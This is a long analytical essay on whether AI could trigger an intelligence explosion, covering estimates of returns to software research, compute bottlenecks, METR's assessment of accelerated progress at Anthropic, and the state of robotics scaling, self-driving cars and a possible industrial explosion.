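Estimates of *r* for software fall on both sides of 1. Besiroglu, Erdil and Ho (2024), in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, estimated *r* at about 0.8 for the chess engine Stockfish, where their data were best. Their estimates for other fields, including computer vision, were mostly above 1 but rested on less data. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, reviewed evidence of this kind and concluded that the feedback loop could well overcome diminishing returns. In a later forecast, Davidson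 and Houlden (2025) used values from 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2. They thought it about 60% likely that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% likely that it would compress more than ten.

A rough calculation shows why the range is so wide. OpenAI's staff grew about tenfold in four years, or 0.83 doublings a year. Estimates of annual gains in algorithmic efficiency run from threefold to sixfold, or 1.6 to 2.6 doublings. Physical compute has grown 3.75-fold a year.

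| What counts as research effort | *r* if efficiency triples each year | *r* if it grows sixfold |
|---|---|---|
| Staff only | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| Staff and compute equally | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Staff and compute equally, but only the AI workforce grows after automation | 0.6 | 0.9 |

(In the last row, the figures are the strength of the loop, which is half of *r* because half of the research input stands still.)

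One company's headcount is a poor measure of the research it benefits from, since ideas also come from universities and rivals. But even with the same data, the estimate ranges from well above 1 to below 1, depending on how much past progress is assumed to have come from people thinking and how much from running more experiments.

### Naam's weaker loop

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, gives a much lower figure. Based on the best current data, he argues, the self-improvement loop has a strength of roughly 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is the strength it would need to sustain itself. A loop that weak amplifies progress from other sources. Ten doublings from new chips and human ideas would lead to about one to two and a half more, and then the effect would die out.

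Much of the disagreement is about how much better software increases research. In the basic model, doubling software efficiency doubles useful research effort. Naam thinks the link is weak. He cites sharp diminishing returns on adding agents, OpenAI's data on how agents perform at real research tasks, and the exponentially growing resources developers have needed to keep up the same pace. If each doubling of software efficiency raised useful research effort by only 15% of a doubling, even an *r* of 1.2 would give a loop strength of 0.18, which is within Naam's range. So someone could accept the estimates of *r* from past research and still agree with him.

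Naam's figure describes a loop built from the AI and data of September 2026, so it doesn't rest on assumptions about machines that nobody has built. But it may not hold for later systems. An AI system that can take over a whole research project may add much more than one that needs a person to step in halfway, so the link could strengthen suddenly as agents become reliable. Naam acknowledges that he could be wrong, that better data is needed, and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. He also expects progress to remain incredibly fast by the standards of nearly any other technology, so his argument against an explosion gives little support to a plateau.

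### Experiments need chips

An AI researcher with a promising idea for training still needs computing power to test it. If the supply of chips is fixed, a million new researchers have to share the computing power that a thousand used to have for their experiments.

How much this matters depends on whether researchers can replace experiments with thought. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is close to zero, the scarcer input limits progress, and ten times as many researchers with the same chips would make hardly any more progress.

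Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily researchers can substitute for compute. Their baseline version gave an elasticity of substitution of about 2.6, which means that an abundance of AI researchers could compensate for a shortage of chips. Their other version gave an incompatible estimate, close to zero, which means that a shortage of chips would hold back research even if AI researchers were abundant.

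The baseline version measures experimentation by research compute alone, so a company with four times as many chips can do four times as much experimenting. The second version measures it by how many experiments a company can run at the scale of its most advanced models. If its research compute and the size of those models both grow fourfold, the company can run no more full-size experiments than before. Which version is right depends on whether results from small models carry over to large ones. Many do, which is why scaling laws exist, and the Chinchilla rule for model size came mostly from runs far smaller than Chinchilla itself. But a method that helps a small model may make no difference to a large one, and some abilities hardly appear in small models.

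Eth and Davidson think that AI researchers could work around both this bottleneck and the months it takes to train a model from scratch. Better algorithms let experiments, as well as final training runs, use less compute, so doubling software efficiency also doubles the number of experiments of a fixed size that the same chips can support. Researchers who think faster can also put more effort into choosing experiments and stopping unpromising ones early. These workarounds seem realistic for small experiments, but they help much less if answering the important questions requires a frontier model, because frontier models keep getting larger.

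With only four companies and two plausible answers, the data can't decide the matter.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Until late 2026, the evidence on AI's contribution to AI research consisted mostly of companies' own statements. Between 12 August and 29 October that year, Anthropic let METR's staff examine that contribution using internal data on pretraining, reinforcement learning, training compute and staffing, along with the test scores of unreleased models. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, METR's staff also held about 15 interviews and worked closely with the two people at Anthropic who probably know most about measuring how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive.

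NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* explains that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. METR had also criticised Anthropic's evidence before. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February case about the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company had relied on a small, coarse staff survey.

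The main public result is METR's finding that Anthropic's internal version of the capability index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The newest data points come from three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. Without them the estimate was about 1.7, the figure in Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, with other benchmarks and with some models left out, and almost every version gave about double the earlier rate.

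Based on all its evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times, and its team did not fully agree.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Something like a research breakthrough or a wave of hiring may have started it, but METR thought such causes didn't explain well why it lasted. Its best guess, with a lot of uncertainty, was that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. If Anthropic's progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and progress without AI would be about 1.2 times as fast as before.

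Some of the supporting evidence is public. In the 80,000 Hours piece *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Rodriguez notes that the speed-up began around the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. One researcher told METR that promising directions had emerged simply because people could give Claude ten ideas and see which worked. For now, AI mostly assists human researchers, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part.

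METR also looked for anything that might stop further progress within 12 months, whether in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data, and found no significant bottleneck. This is the most direct evidence available against the view that experiments already hold AI research back. But METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it said it was not confident in the finding. Anthropic also removed the supporting analysis from the public version.

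Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could help other companies go faster too. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and METR says the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. Outsiders can examine the change of slope, but they have to take the 80% and the finding on bottlenecks largely on trust.

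### What else could explain the speed-up

Anthropic had once explained the upward bend in its index differently. In its spring 2026 analysis of Mythos Preview, it attributed the bend to advances by human researchers, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of that analysis. The size of the bend was also uncertain, because it depended on where the break was placed. Placing it at Claude Opus 4.5 gave a 1.86-fold rise in the slope, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, while placing it at Opus 4.6 gave a more than fourfold rise.

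Both explanations could be partly right, because human breakthroughs could have started the acceleration and AI could have kept it going. METR agrees that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025, and thinks AI's share has grown since. But most of the evidence for that growth is secret, so outsiders can't check whether it happened as METR describes.

Part of the bend may also be a one-off jump from the larger Mythos models. According to Rodriguez, Toby Ord finds that, after allowing for such a jump, the index has been rising only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the test scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of its evidence that Anthropic allowed it to publish. That is a fair description of METR's position, but readers would have to trust evidence they can't see to set aside an objection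 to the published scores.

Another explanation for the speed-up is that Anthropic increased its inputs. METR's result excludes faster growth in training compute, but Anthropic could also have added staff, data or computation for the agents that do research. It is hard to separate AI's contribution from ordinary spending on that computation. If Anthropic gets more research done because it runs far more agents on far more chips, then part of the speed-up came from higher spending and could not be repeated on a flat budget. METR had data on spending on agents, so it was in a position to consider this. A speed-up that came mostly from better agents would be much more informative about growth after AGI than one that came mostly from more agents.

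Other companies' models show little acceleration, which also counts against a general one. Epoch AI's index of the best available models has risen fairly steadily since September 2024, and OpenAI's internal version has risen only slightly faster. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or that it had tuned its models less closely to the tests. If Anthropic was catching up, its earlier rate was unusually low, and doubling it was easier than it looks. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

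METR lists that low starting rate among the reasons it might have overestimated the acceleration, along with the index's focus on tasks that are easy to check. It might also have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates seem to have risen again recently and the index has sometimes lagged behind what models can do in practice. On balance, the public evidence makes some acceleration at Anthropic very likely and a doubling plausible, but it gives much weaker support to any particular estimate of how much of the acceleration is due to AI.

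### How hard AI must already be working

Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled Anthropic's pace, it must have sped up the researchers by far more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Better algorithms are only one source of progress, and growth in training compute has not accelerated. For overall progress to be twice as fast, algorithms therefore have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, or 2 to 3 times with some allowance for uncertainty. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the experiments are unchanged, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. The required speed-up in labour keeps rising because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra estimates, with great uncertainty, that it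 is about tenfold today.

She explains that a tenfold speed-up would be more like giving every researcher ten days for each calendar day than like making the team ten times larger, because ten people don't get ten times as much done in an hour as one person.

Anthropic's staff gave a figure similar to Cotra's calculation. In informal polls, users of its most capable internal model said that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People answered them with little effort, and an individual's speed-up doesn't translate directly into a company's. In a broader survey by METR (2026), participants estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. They weren't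 using Anthropic's newest models, so the survey doesn't contradict the polls, but the results show that estimates depend heavily on what people are asked.

Counts of lines of code have the same weakness. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, still argues that under standard economic assumptions such an increase implies that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. The argument holds only if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

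Anthropic's own statements gradually moved closer to METR's. In August it told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same document, in which Anthropic thought it plausible that the speedup factor exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic said in a later filing for its stock-market listing that it had crossed its own line, defined as two years of progress in one.

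### From one doubling to an explosion

Rodriguez says that if the speed-up keeps growing, two years of progress, which now take one year, could later take six months, then three months, then six weeks. At tenfold a year, two years of progress is a hundredfold gain in effective compute, or about 6.6 doublings. If software alone had to supply each further hundredfold gain, an *r* of slightly under 1.2, which isn't an extreme assumption in the growth model, would be enough to make each gain take half as long as the one before.

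So far, however, there has been only one acceleration, which isn't enough to estimate *r* from. A jump in research effort speeds up progress whatever the returns are, and the returns affect the pace later, as improvements become harder to find. Suppose that AI makes Anthropic's researchers ten times as productive and then gets no more helpful. With *r* at 1.2 and algorithms that would otherwise triple in efficiency each year, the company would eventually be about two and a half years ahead of its old schedule, and progress would then return to its old pace. For progress to stay twice as fast, the help from AI has to keep growing. For progress to get faster still, that help has to grow faster than the difficulty of finding improvements.

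The present speed-up is therefore good evidence that AI can do useful AI research, which some sceptics doubted, and that experiments are not yet a tight constraint. It is much weaker evidence about how long the gains would last. Forecasters have still changed their views considerably. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and after METR's report he shifted substantially towards superintelligence within one to two years. Cotra says that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, implies superintelligence within a year. Naam had argued in September that there were no signs of acceleration. METR's finding counts against that part of his case, but his doubts about work outside tests with clear answers remain.

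At Anthropic today, people still choose the research problems and judge the results, which makes them a bottleneck of the kind Thorstad describes. An AGI that met the Forecasting Research Institute's strict definition would remove most of that bottleneck, but it is less certain that it would also supply the rare ideas that change a field. According to The Decoder, Anthropic considers it unclear whether current training methods can produce such ideas, but points out that they come years apart and that most progress in between is incremental work of the kind Claude already does well.

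The supply of chips could limit research done by AI. Anthropic's speed-up happened while compute was growing fast, and METR looked only 12 months ahead for bottlenecks. If AGI arrived after growth in chips had slowed, and Whitfill and Wu's more pessimistic estimate were right, the number of AI researchers would hardly matter. Their pace would depend on the supply of new compute, and therefore on how quickly people or machines could build more chip factories.

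## What scaling has achieved in robotics

Almost all the evidence for continued improvement so far concerns software. Robots might not improve in the same way, since they have to act in real time and can damage what they handle. Researchers began to study the question seriously only recently. *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (Sartor and Thompson, 2024) counted four papers on large, general-purpose robot models in 2021 and more than two thousand by the end of 2024.

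### How a robot learns to fold a shirt

Many of today's leading robot models are vision-language-action models. Developers take a model that can already process images and text, then train it to produce movements. A well-documented example is π0.7, from the American company Physical Intelligence. About four billion of its five billion parameters come from Gemma 3, a model that Google trained on images and text (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026, *π0.7*). A smaller network, the "action expert", turns the larger one's internal signals into commands for the arms. The model receives up to four camera views, the positions of the joints and an instruction. It plans 50 small movements at a time, about one second's worth on most of the robots, and the robot carries out 15 or 25 before switching to a new plan.

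Developers first train such a model by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control, and the model learns to predict the person's next movements from the camera images, much as a language model learns to predict the next token. A robot trained only by imitation rarely becomes faster or more reliable than the person who steered it, and a small mistake can put it in a position that no demonstration covered.

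Practice through reinforcement learning helps with both. Physical Intelligence first used it to train a separate specialist model for each of several tasks, such as making espresso and folding laundry. It then trained π0.7 on recordings of those specialists, along with demonstrations, failed attempts and videos of people. Labels on the robot recordings gave their speed, their quality on a scale of 1 to 5, and any mistakes, so that the model could learn from bad attempts without copying them. When the robot is working, the prompt specifies a quality of 5 and no mistakes. The general model matched the specialists' success rates and finished laundry and box building faster than they did.

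This design gives the fourth premise some support, because most of the robot model is an ordinary AI model, and a better one should make the robot better at understanding what people want. In one test, the robot had to move food from a microwave to a fridge, although its training data showed only the opposite. It needed help from a separate image model, trained largely on web data, which drew what the scene should look like after the next step. But to learn how hard to pull on a fridge door, a robot needs data on movement, which is much scarcer than pictures and text.

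### Scaling laws drawn through a few points

In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) ran one of the first careful tests of whether robots have scaling laws like those of language models. They recorded more than 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and ran over 15,000 trials on real robots. For two tasks, pouring water and placing a computer mouse on its pad, they trained models on data from 1 to 32 environments, objects, or environment-object pairs. They then tested each model on environments or objects absent from its training data, and people scored every step.

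The gap between the robot's score and a perfect one shrank roughly as a power law as the number of environments or objects grew. Extra demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping. With 32 environment-object pairs and 50 demonstrations for each, the robot succeeded about 90% of the time in new places. Lin and colleagues then got similar results for folding towels and unplugging chargers by applying the same method to data that four people collected in one afternoon.

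With that method, it takes little effort to train a robot to fold a towel in almost any room, but the robot can only fold towels. Lin and colleagues didn't study whether robots generalize to new tasks, which they thought would require data from thousands of tasks. They predicted that a score of 0.99 on the mouse task would take 1,191 pairs, 37 times as many as they had used, and left that prediction for others to test.

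Sartor and Thompson looked for a broader pattern in 327 published papers. Wherever researchers had measured a robot's success rate at three or more scales, they fitted

error rate = (*A*/*D*)ᵃ + *E*

where *D* is the amount of data and *E* is the irreducible error. (They write the exponents as negative numbers.) The table shows what the exponents imply if *E* is zero, which is generous. The exponents for Lin and colleagues refer to the number of environments or objects, and to testers' scores instead of success rates.

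| Fit | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error | Data needed to cut it from 20% to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, steepest | 0.844 | 2.3 times | 35 times |
| Lin and colleagues, shallowest | 0.446 | 4.7 times | 830 times |
| Sartor and Thompson, familiar tasks | 0.389 | 5.9 times | 2,200 times |
| Sartor and Thompson, all tasks | 0.276 | 12 times | 52,000 times |
| Sartor and Thompson, unfamiliar tasks | 0.155 | 88 times | 250 million times |

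Given the average exponents, a developer could plausibly collect enough data to make a robot reliable at a few chosen tasks, but could never collect enough to make it equally reliable at all unfamiliar ones.

These exponents are much less certain than those for language models. In the median data study that Sartor and Thompson collected, the largest dataset was only ten times the size of the smallest. Many studies had just three data points, and a formula with three adjustable constants can fit almost any three points that show diminishing returns, so the close fits they report are weak evidence that robot performance follows a power law. Lin and colleagues had six points per curve and still decided against fitting a third constant. Sartor and Thompson also averaged only exponents that showed positive but diminishing returns, which left out 13% of the studies. They conclude that robots improve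 faster with scale than language models do, but this compares robots' task failures with language models' prediction error, which may fall at different rates.

The start-up Generalist has trained models on far more data than this, although its results are self-reported and outsiders haven't reproduced them. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, describes models trained on 270,000 hours of recorded manual work. Models with one billion parameters soon stopped improving, while those with six or seven billion kept getting better. For large enough models, the error on a task after fine-tuning fell as a power law in the amount of pretraining data.

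That prediction error measures how well the model predicts the next movement, not how often the robot succeeds. Lin and colleagues found that a similar measure often fails to track performance on a real robot. Generalist says that success rates on real robots also rose with more training data, and that its evaluators didn't know which model they were judging. This result matters more, but the company published a power law only for prediction error.

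Forecasters have much less evidence for extending robotics scaling curves far past AGI than for extending those of language models. Scaling laws for language models have held across six orders of magnitude in model size. In robotics, Lin and colleagues' fits span one and a half orders of magnitude in data, the median study in the meta-analysis spans one, and Generalist's comparison of model sizes spans less than one. These narrower ranges don't suggest that robot learning is about to plateau. In August 2026, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reported that prediction error was still falling after eight months of continuous training.

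### Success on new tasks

Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks in its training data. On unfamiliar tasks, or familiar ones with a different robot, it succeeds 60% to 80% of the time. In the most impressive example, it folded shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although the company only had recordings of smaller, lighter arms folding laundry. It succeeded 80% of the time, and it grasped the cloth from directly above, which suits the larger arms, instead of at an angle as people had done with the smaller ones. Google DeepMind reported similar transfer between robots in 2025 with its Gemini Robotics 1.5 model.

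It is hard to say whether a task is unfamiliar to a robot when the training set is so large. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, describes a robot that had to put a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no demonstrations. A search of the training data found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer and some related data from another laboratory. Given only the overall instruction, the robot made a few false starts and did part of the job. It did much better when a person gave it spoken instructions for each step, and the company could then use those instructions to train a model to give them automatically.

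Such tasks take up to five minutes, while METR's latest time horizon for software is about 40 hours. Nobody has measured the two in the same way, but differences in method can't explain a gap this large. Few independent tests exist. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, an academic contest with 50 long household tasks in simulation, the winning entry scored 26%, including credit for partly finished tasks. That entry was based on an earlier Physical Intelligence model, so later models may do better.

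Robots are also starting to learn from very few examples. Generalist showed GEN-1.5 one demonstration of each of ten simple tasks, such as opening a jar. Each demonstration lasted 3 to 12 seconds, and the model then succeeded 59% of the time on average. With five minutes of data per task and ten small adjustments to the model, the average rose to 83%. Generalist calls these success rates modest, but a few years earlier, a new task usually required a new round of data collection.

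### Speed and the last one per cent

Factories need robots that almost never fail. Generalist says its GEN-1 model, announced in April 2026, succeeds 99% of the time at folding boxes, packing phones and servicing robot vacuum cleaners, after training on about an hour of robot data for each task. The earlier GEN-0 averaged 64% on the same tasks. GEN-1 folds a box in 12.1 seconds, compared with about 34 seconds for earlier models, and Generalist says it can work faster than the people who demonstrated the task.

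More data can explain only a small part of that gain. The failure rate fell from 36% to 1% in five months, while the training data grew from 270,000 hours to just over 500,000. At Sartor and Thompson's average exponent, that much extra data would cut errors by about 16%. Generalist also used more computation, reinforcement learning, better training methods, and new techniques for running the model. As with language models, new methods produced gains that a larger dataset alone would not have, so the scaling laws probably understate how fast robots can improve.

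Even 99% leaves a lot of failures. A robot that folds a box every 12 seconds makes about 300 attempts an hour:

| Success rate | Average time between failures |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1 minute |
| 99% | 20 minutes |
| 99.9% | 3.3 hours |
| 99.99% | 33 hours |

Generalist has shown GEN-1 folding more than 200 boxes in a row. With a 99% success rate, a run of 200 would happen about 13% of the time, so either the robot is somewhat more reliable than that or the company filmed a good run. GEN-1's run of 1,800 packed blocks is stronger evidence of reliability, because at 99% it would almost never happen. Generalist acknowledges that some tasks haven't reached 99%, and that others would need a higher rate to be useful.

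Robots can sell before they reach 99.99% reliability, however. If a robot fails three times an hour and a remote worker takes two minutes to fix each failure, one worker can look after ten robots. In February 2026 a partner of Physical Intelligence reported that success rates and throughput at its customers' sites were rising with each new model, and saw no sign of a slowdown. The partner still employed a team to step in remotely. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, has reported that its robots ran for more than 1,250 hours at a BMW factory and loaded over 90,000 metal parts. Jobs like these can fund further development, but they are much narrower than housework, and a remote worker can't undo some of the mistakes a robot could make in a home, such as dropping a baby.

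### The 100,000-year data gap

A language model can learn from trillions of words that people wrote for other reasons. Robots have no comparable record of how people handle objects, according to *Ars Technica*'s *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*. In 2025, Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated this data gap at about 100,000 years, the time a person would need to read all the text used to train a large language model.

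A hundred thousand years is 876 million hours, about 1,750 times Generalist's half a million hours, which come to 57 years. At the 10,000 hours a week Generalist was collecting in late 2025, closing the gap would take almost 1,700 years, or about eleven if the pace doubled every year.

The comparison is rough because an hour of handling objects may teach a robot more or less than an hour of reading teaches a language model, and because π0.7 already gets much of its knowledge of the world from text and images. Nobody knows how much movement data a capable general-purpose robot would need. Goldberg's estimate is therefore a good reason to doubt that robots will match the pace of language models in the next few years, but a weak reason to expect their progress to stop permanently.

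Researchers have tried to close the gap in several ways, including simulation, which can produce data as fast as computers can run it. Ai, Liu Dai and colleagues trained a single controller on about 1,000 simulated robots with different bodies, including humanoids and six-legged machines, and it then worked on real robots without further training. Simulation works well for walking, which depends mostly on the robot's own body and the ground. Cloth, food and tangled cables are much harder to simulate accurately, and robots that handle them have so far depended more on real data.

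People are another source of data. Generalist pays people to wear pincers on their hands that record what they do at work and at home, which is cheaper than steering a robot by remote control. GEN-1's initial training used no robot data. Physical Intelligence has also found that larger robot models learn better from videos of people. If that trend continues, the supply of useful data is far larger than one would expect from the number of robots.

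Goldberg wants engineers to use conventional methods to make robots good enough to sell, then collect data while the robots work. A fleet of 100,000 robots running day and night would record 100,000 years of data in one year, but most of it would be repetitive, and repetitive data helps little. Ai and colleagues trained one version of π0.7 without the most varied fifth of its robot data and another without a random fifth. The first did much worse on new tasks, while the second did well. Data from a fleet in 100,000 different homes would therefore be much more useful than data from one that packed the same boxes in a few warehouses, but robots have to be fairly reliable before people will let them into their homes.

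Fleets would also speed up practice. One robot would take about 140 days to attempt folding a box a million times, while a thousand robots could do it in under four hours. But more chips don't make the physical folding faster, which puts robots at a permanent disadvantage to software. AlphaZero, for example, could play games against itself as fast as its hardware allowed.

### Touch

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot vacuum maker iRobot, thinks more data of the same kind won't make robots dexterous, because almost none of it includes touch. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he notes that a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors and describes an experiment in which a person with numbed fingertips took about four times as long to light a match. Cameras can't show how firmly a person grips something or whether it has started to slip, and researchers have no large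 collections of touch data to train on.

Recent results show that a robot can do more without touch than one might expect. According to Ai and colleagues, π0.7 receives camera images and joint positions but no touch readings, and its robots have simple two-fingered grippers. It still peels vegetables, makes espresso and folds shirts. But a simple gripper is good enough for these tasks, and the robot can see most of what matters. Finding keys in a pocket or fastening a necklace this way would be much harder.

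Another result from the shirt-folding test casts more doubt on the fourth premise. Ai and colleagues asked ten of the company's most experienced remote operators, with 375 hours of practice on average, to fold shirts with the same industrial arms for the first time. They succeeded 80.6% of the time, about as often as the model. These people can presumably fold a shirt with their own hands almost every time, so their failures came mostly from the robot's body and their unfamiliarity with it. Practice would have improved their results, but the test shows that human intelligence controlling today's hardware doesn't immediately give human dexterity. A more intelligent model might therefore need better hands before it could do much better work.

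Building better hands is an engineering problem, and nothing suggests it is unsolvable. Developers could also add touch sensors to the pincers that people already wear, which would directly address Brooks's objection. But they would have almost no touch data to start with, and the half a million hours already recorded would only partly help.

### Self-driving cars

Among robots, cars have the longest record of attempts at full autonomy. Driving looks easier than housework because a car mainly has to avoid touching anything. Google started its self-driving project in 2009, and its co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would have the technology within five years. Elon Musk predicted in 2019 that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but neither his prediction nor Brin's came true.

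Driverless car technology kept improving after the missed deadlines. Google's project became Waymo, which opened a service without drivers to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By September 2025 its cars had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel. By Waymo's own analysis, they had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Driverless cars did prove workable, though the last few per cent of the problem took longer to solve than some people had expected.

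In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Waymo researchers trained models on about 500,000 hours of driving to predict how cars and pedestrians would move. The error fell as a power law in training computation, and larger models also drove better in simulation. As computation increased, the best model size grew about 1.5 times as fast as the amount of data, whereas the Chinchilla study found that the two should grow equally fast for language models. This is some of the best evidence that scaling works in the physical world, although Waymo already had a large fleet to collect data.

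METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) suggests that progress has been much slower in driving than in software. It estimated that the time horizon for Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, doubled about every 20 months, while the one for competition mathematics doubled about every 3 months. At these rates, the driving horizon would grow by a factor of 8 over five years, and the mathematics horizon by a factor of about a million.

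A field can also lag behind without improving more slowly. In the same comparison, agents that operate a computer through its screen or browser had horizons about 50 times shorter than those in most other fields, but their horizons doubled at a similar rate. This put them roughly two years behind. If robots are like these agents, the fourth premise will be true after a delay, but if they are like Tesla's cars, the gap between software and robots will keep widening. The studies of robot hands cover too few years to show which comparison is better.

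When reliability doubles slowly, reaching a high level also takes many years. A car that needs human help every two hours would need about 13 doublings to need it only once in 20,000 hours, which would take 22 years at 20 months per doubling. Waymo reached driverless operation sooner by making the problem easier. Its cars stay within areas that it has mapped in detail, carry laser sensors and radar as well as cameras, and can get advice from remote staff when a situation is unclear. Other robots may likewise become dependable at fixed warehouse jobs long before they can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

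## Whether AGI would carry robotics and physical production with it

So far, human engineers have done most of the work of improving robots. An AGI could take over much of that work, writing controllers, building simulators and designing hardware. Progress in machine intelligence might therefore cause progress in robotics, which gives the fourth premise support beyond an analogy.

Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that AGI would bring robotics and physical production with it. Remote jobs such as animation and mechanical engineering require real-time control, spatial reasoning and physical prediction, so a system that could do every remote job would have these skills and could use them to operate machinery. Binder doesn't think hardware is the obstacle. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for over half a century, and people have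 handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. Amputees farm and weld with a prosthesis that has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch.

These examples show that a good mind can do a lot with simple hands, but they are weaker evidence about speed and reliability. The experienced operators who folded shirts with industrial arms failed about a fifth of the time, and an amputee with a hook often has a healthy hand as well. The argument also depends on the definition of AGI. A median person can drive a forklift but can't design one, so a machine at that level would be a useful operator well before it was a useful robotics engineer.

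In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about what limits today's humanoid robots. Cotra thinks they are held back more by their brains than by their bodies. Lee, a journalist who has long covered self-driving cars, thinks the bodies aren't good enough either. He worries about their hands and about repairs, since a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week isn't worth buying, however intelligent its software is.

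### From directing workers to building factories

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes how AGI could lead to rapid physical growth. They expect this to start later than an intelligence explosion and to proceed more slowly, in three stages:

1. **AI directs human workers.** Workers wear cameras and microphones, and AI tells them what to do.
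2. **Robots replace the workers.** Automated factories make the machines that build more factories.
3. **Nanotechnology takes over.** Very small machines copy themselves much faster than large ones can.

The first stage needs no new robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that better instructions could double the average worker's output, better management could triple firms' output, and former office workers could double the manual workforce, for a combined increase of about tenfold. The estimate for firms is probably too high because it compares the best firms with the average, and some of the best owe their lead to newer equipment or a good location rather than better decisions.

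The speed of the second stage depends on how long automated factories take to produce as much equipment as they contain. In 2022, American manufacturers produced about 48 cents of value for every dollar of physical capital they owned, which suggests a doubling time of about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think running factories day and night under better management could reduce this to a year or less.

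They also estimate how quickly a robot could pay for itself. An American labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three shifts a day at twice the average pace would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would earn back its price in five months. Having to build new factories, and to build them quickly, would lengthen this to between one and two years. Cheap cognitive labour would reduce it to about one year. For comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

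Growth would then speed up if robots became cheaper to make. Based on other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. If it takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each, the next three would take 18 months in total and the three after that nine months. The total would never exceed six years, however many doublings there were. In that time, 100,000 humanoids would become 100 trillion, the number Davidson and Hadshar think 5% of the sunlight reaching the earth could power.

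By the end of 30 doublings, the robots would be doubling every few hours, while fruit flies need days, so the formula is not very reliable over that range. Davidson and Hadshar treat a doubling time of days or weeks as the limit, and they call the note rough. Their estimate of the starting speed is more useful because it is based on existing factories and wages.

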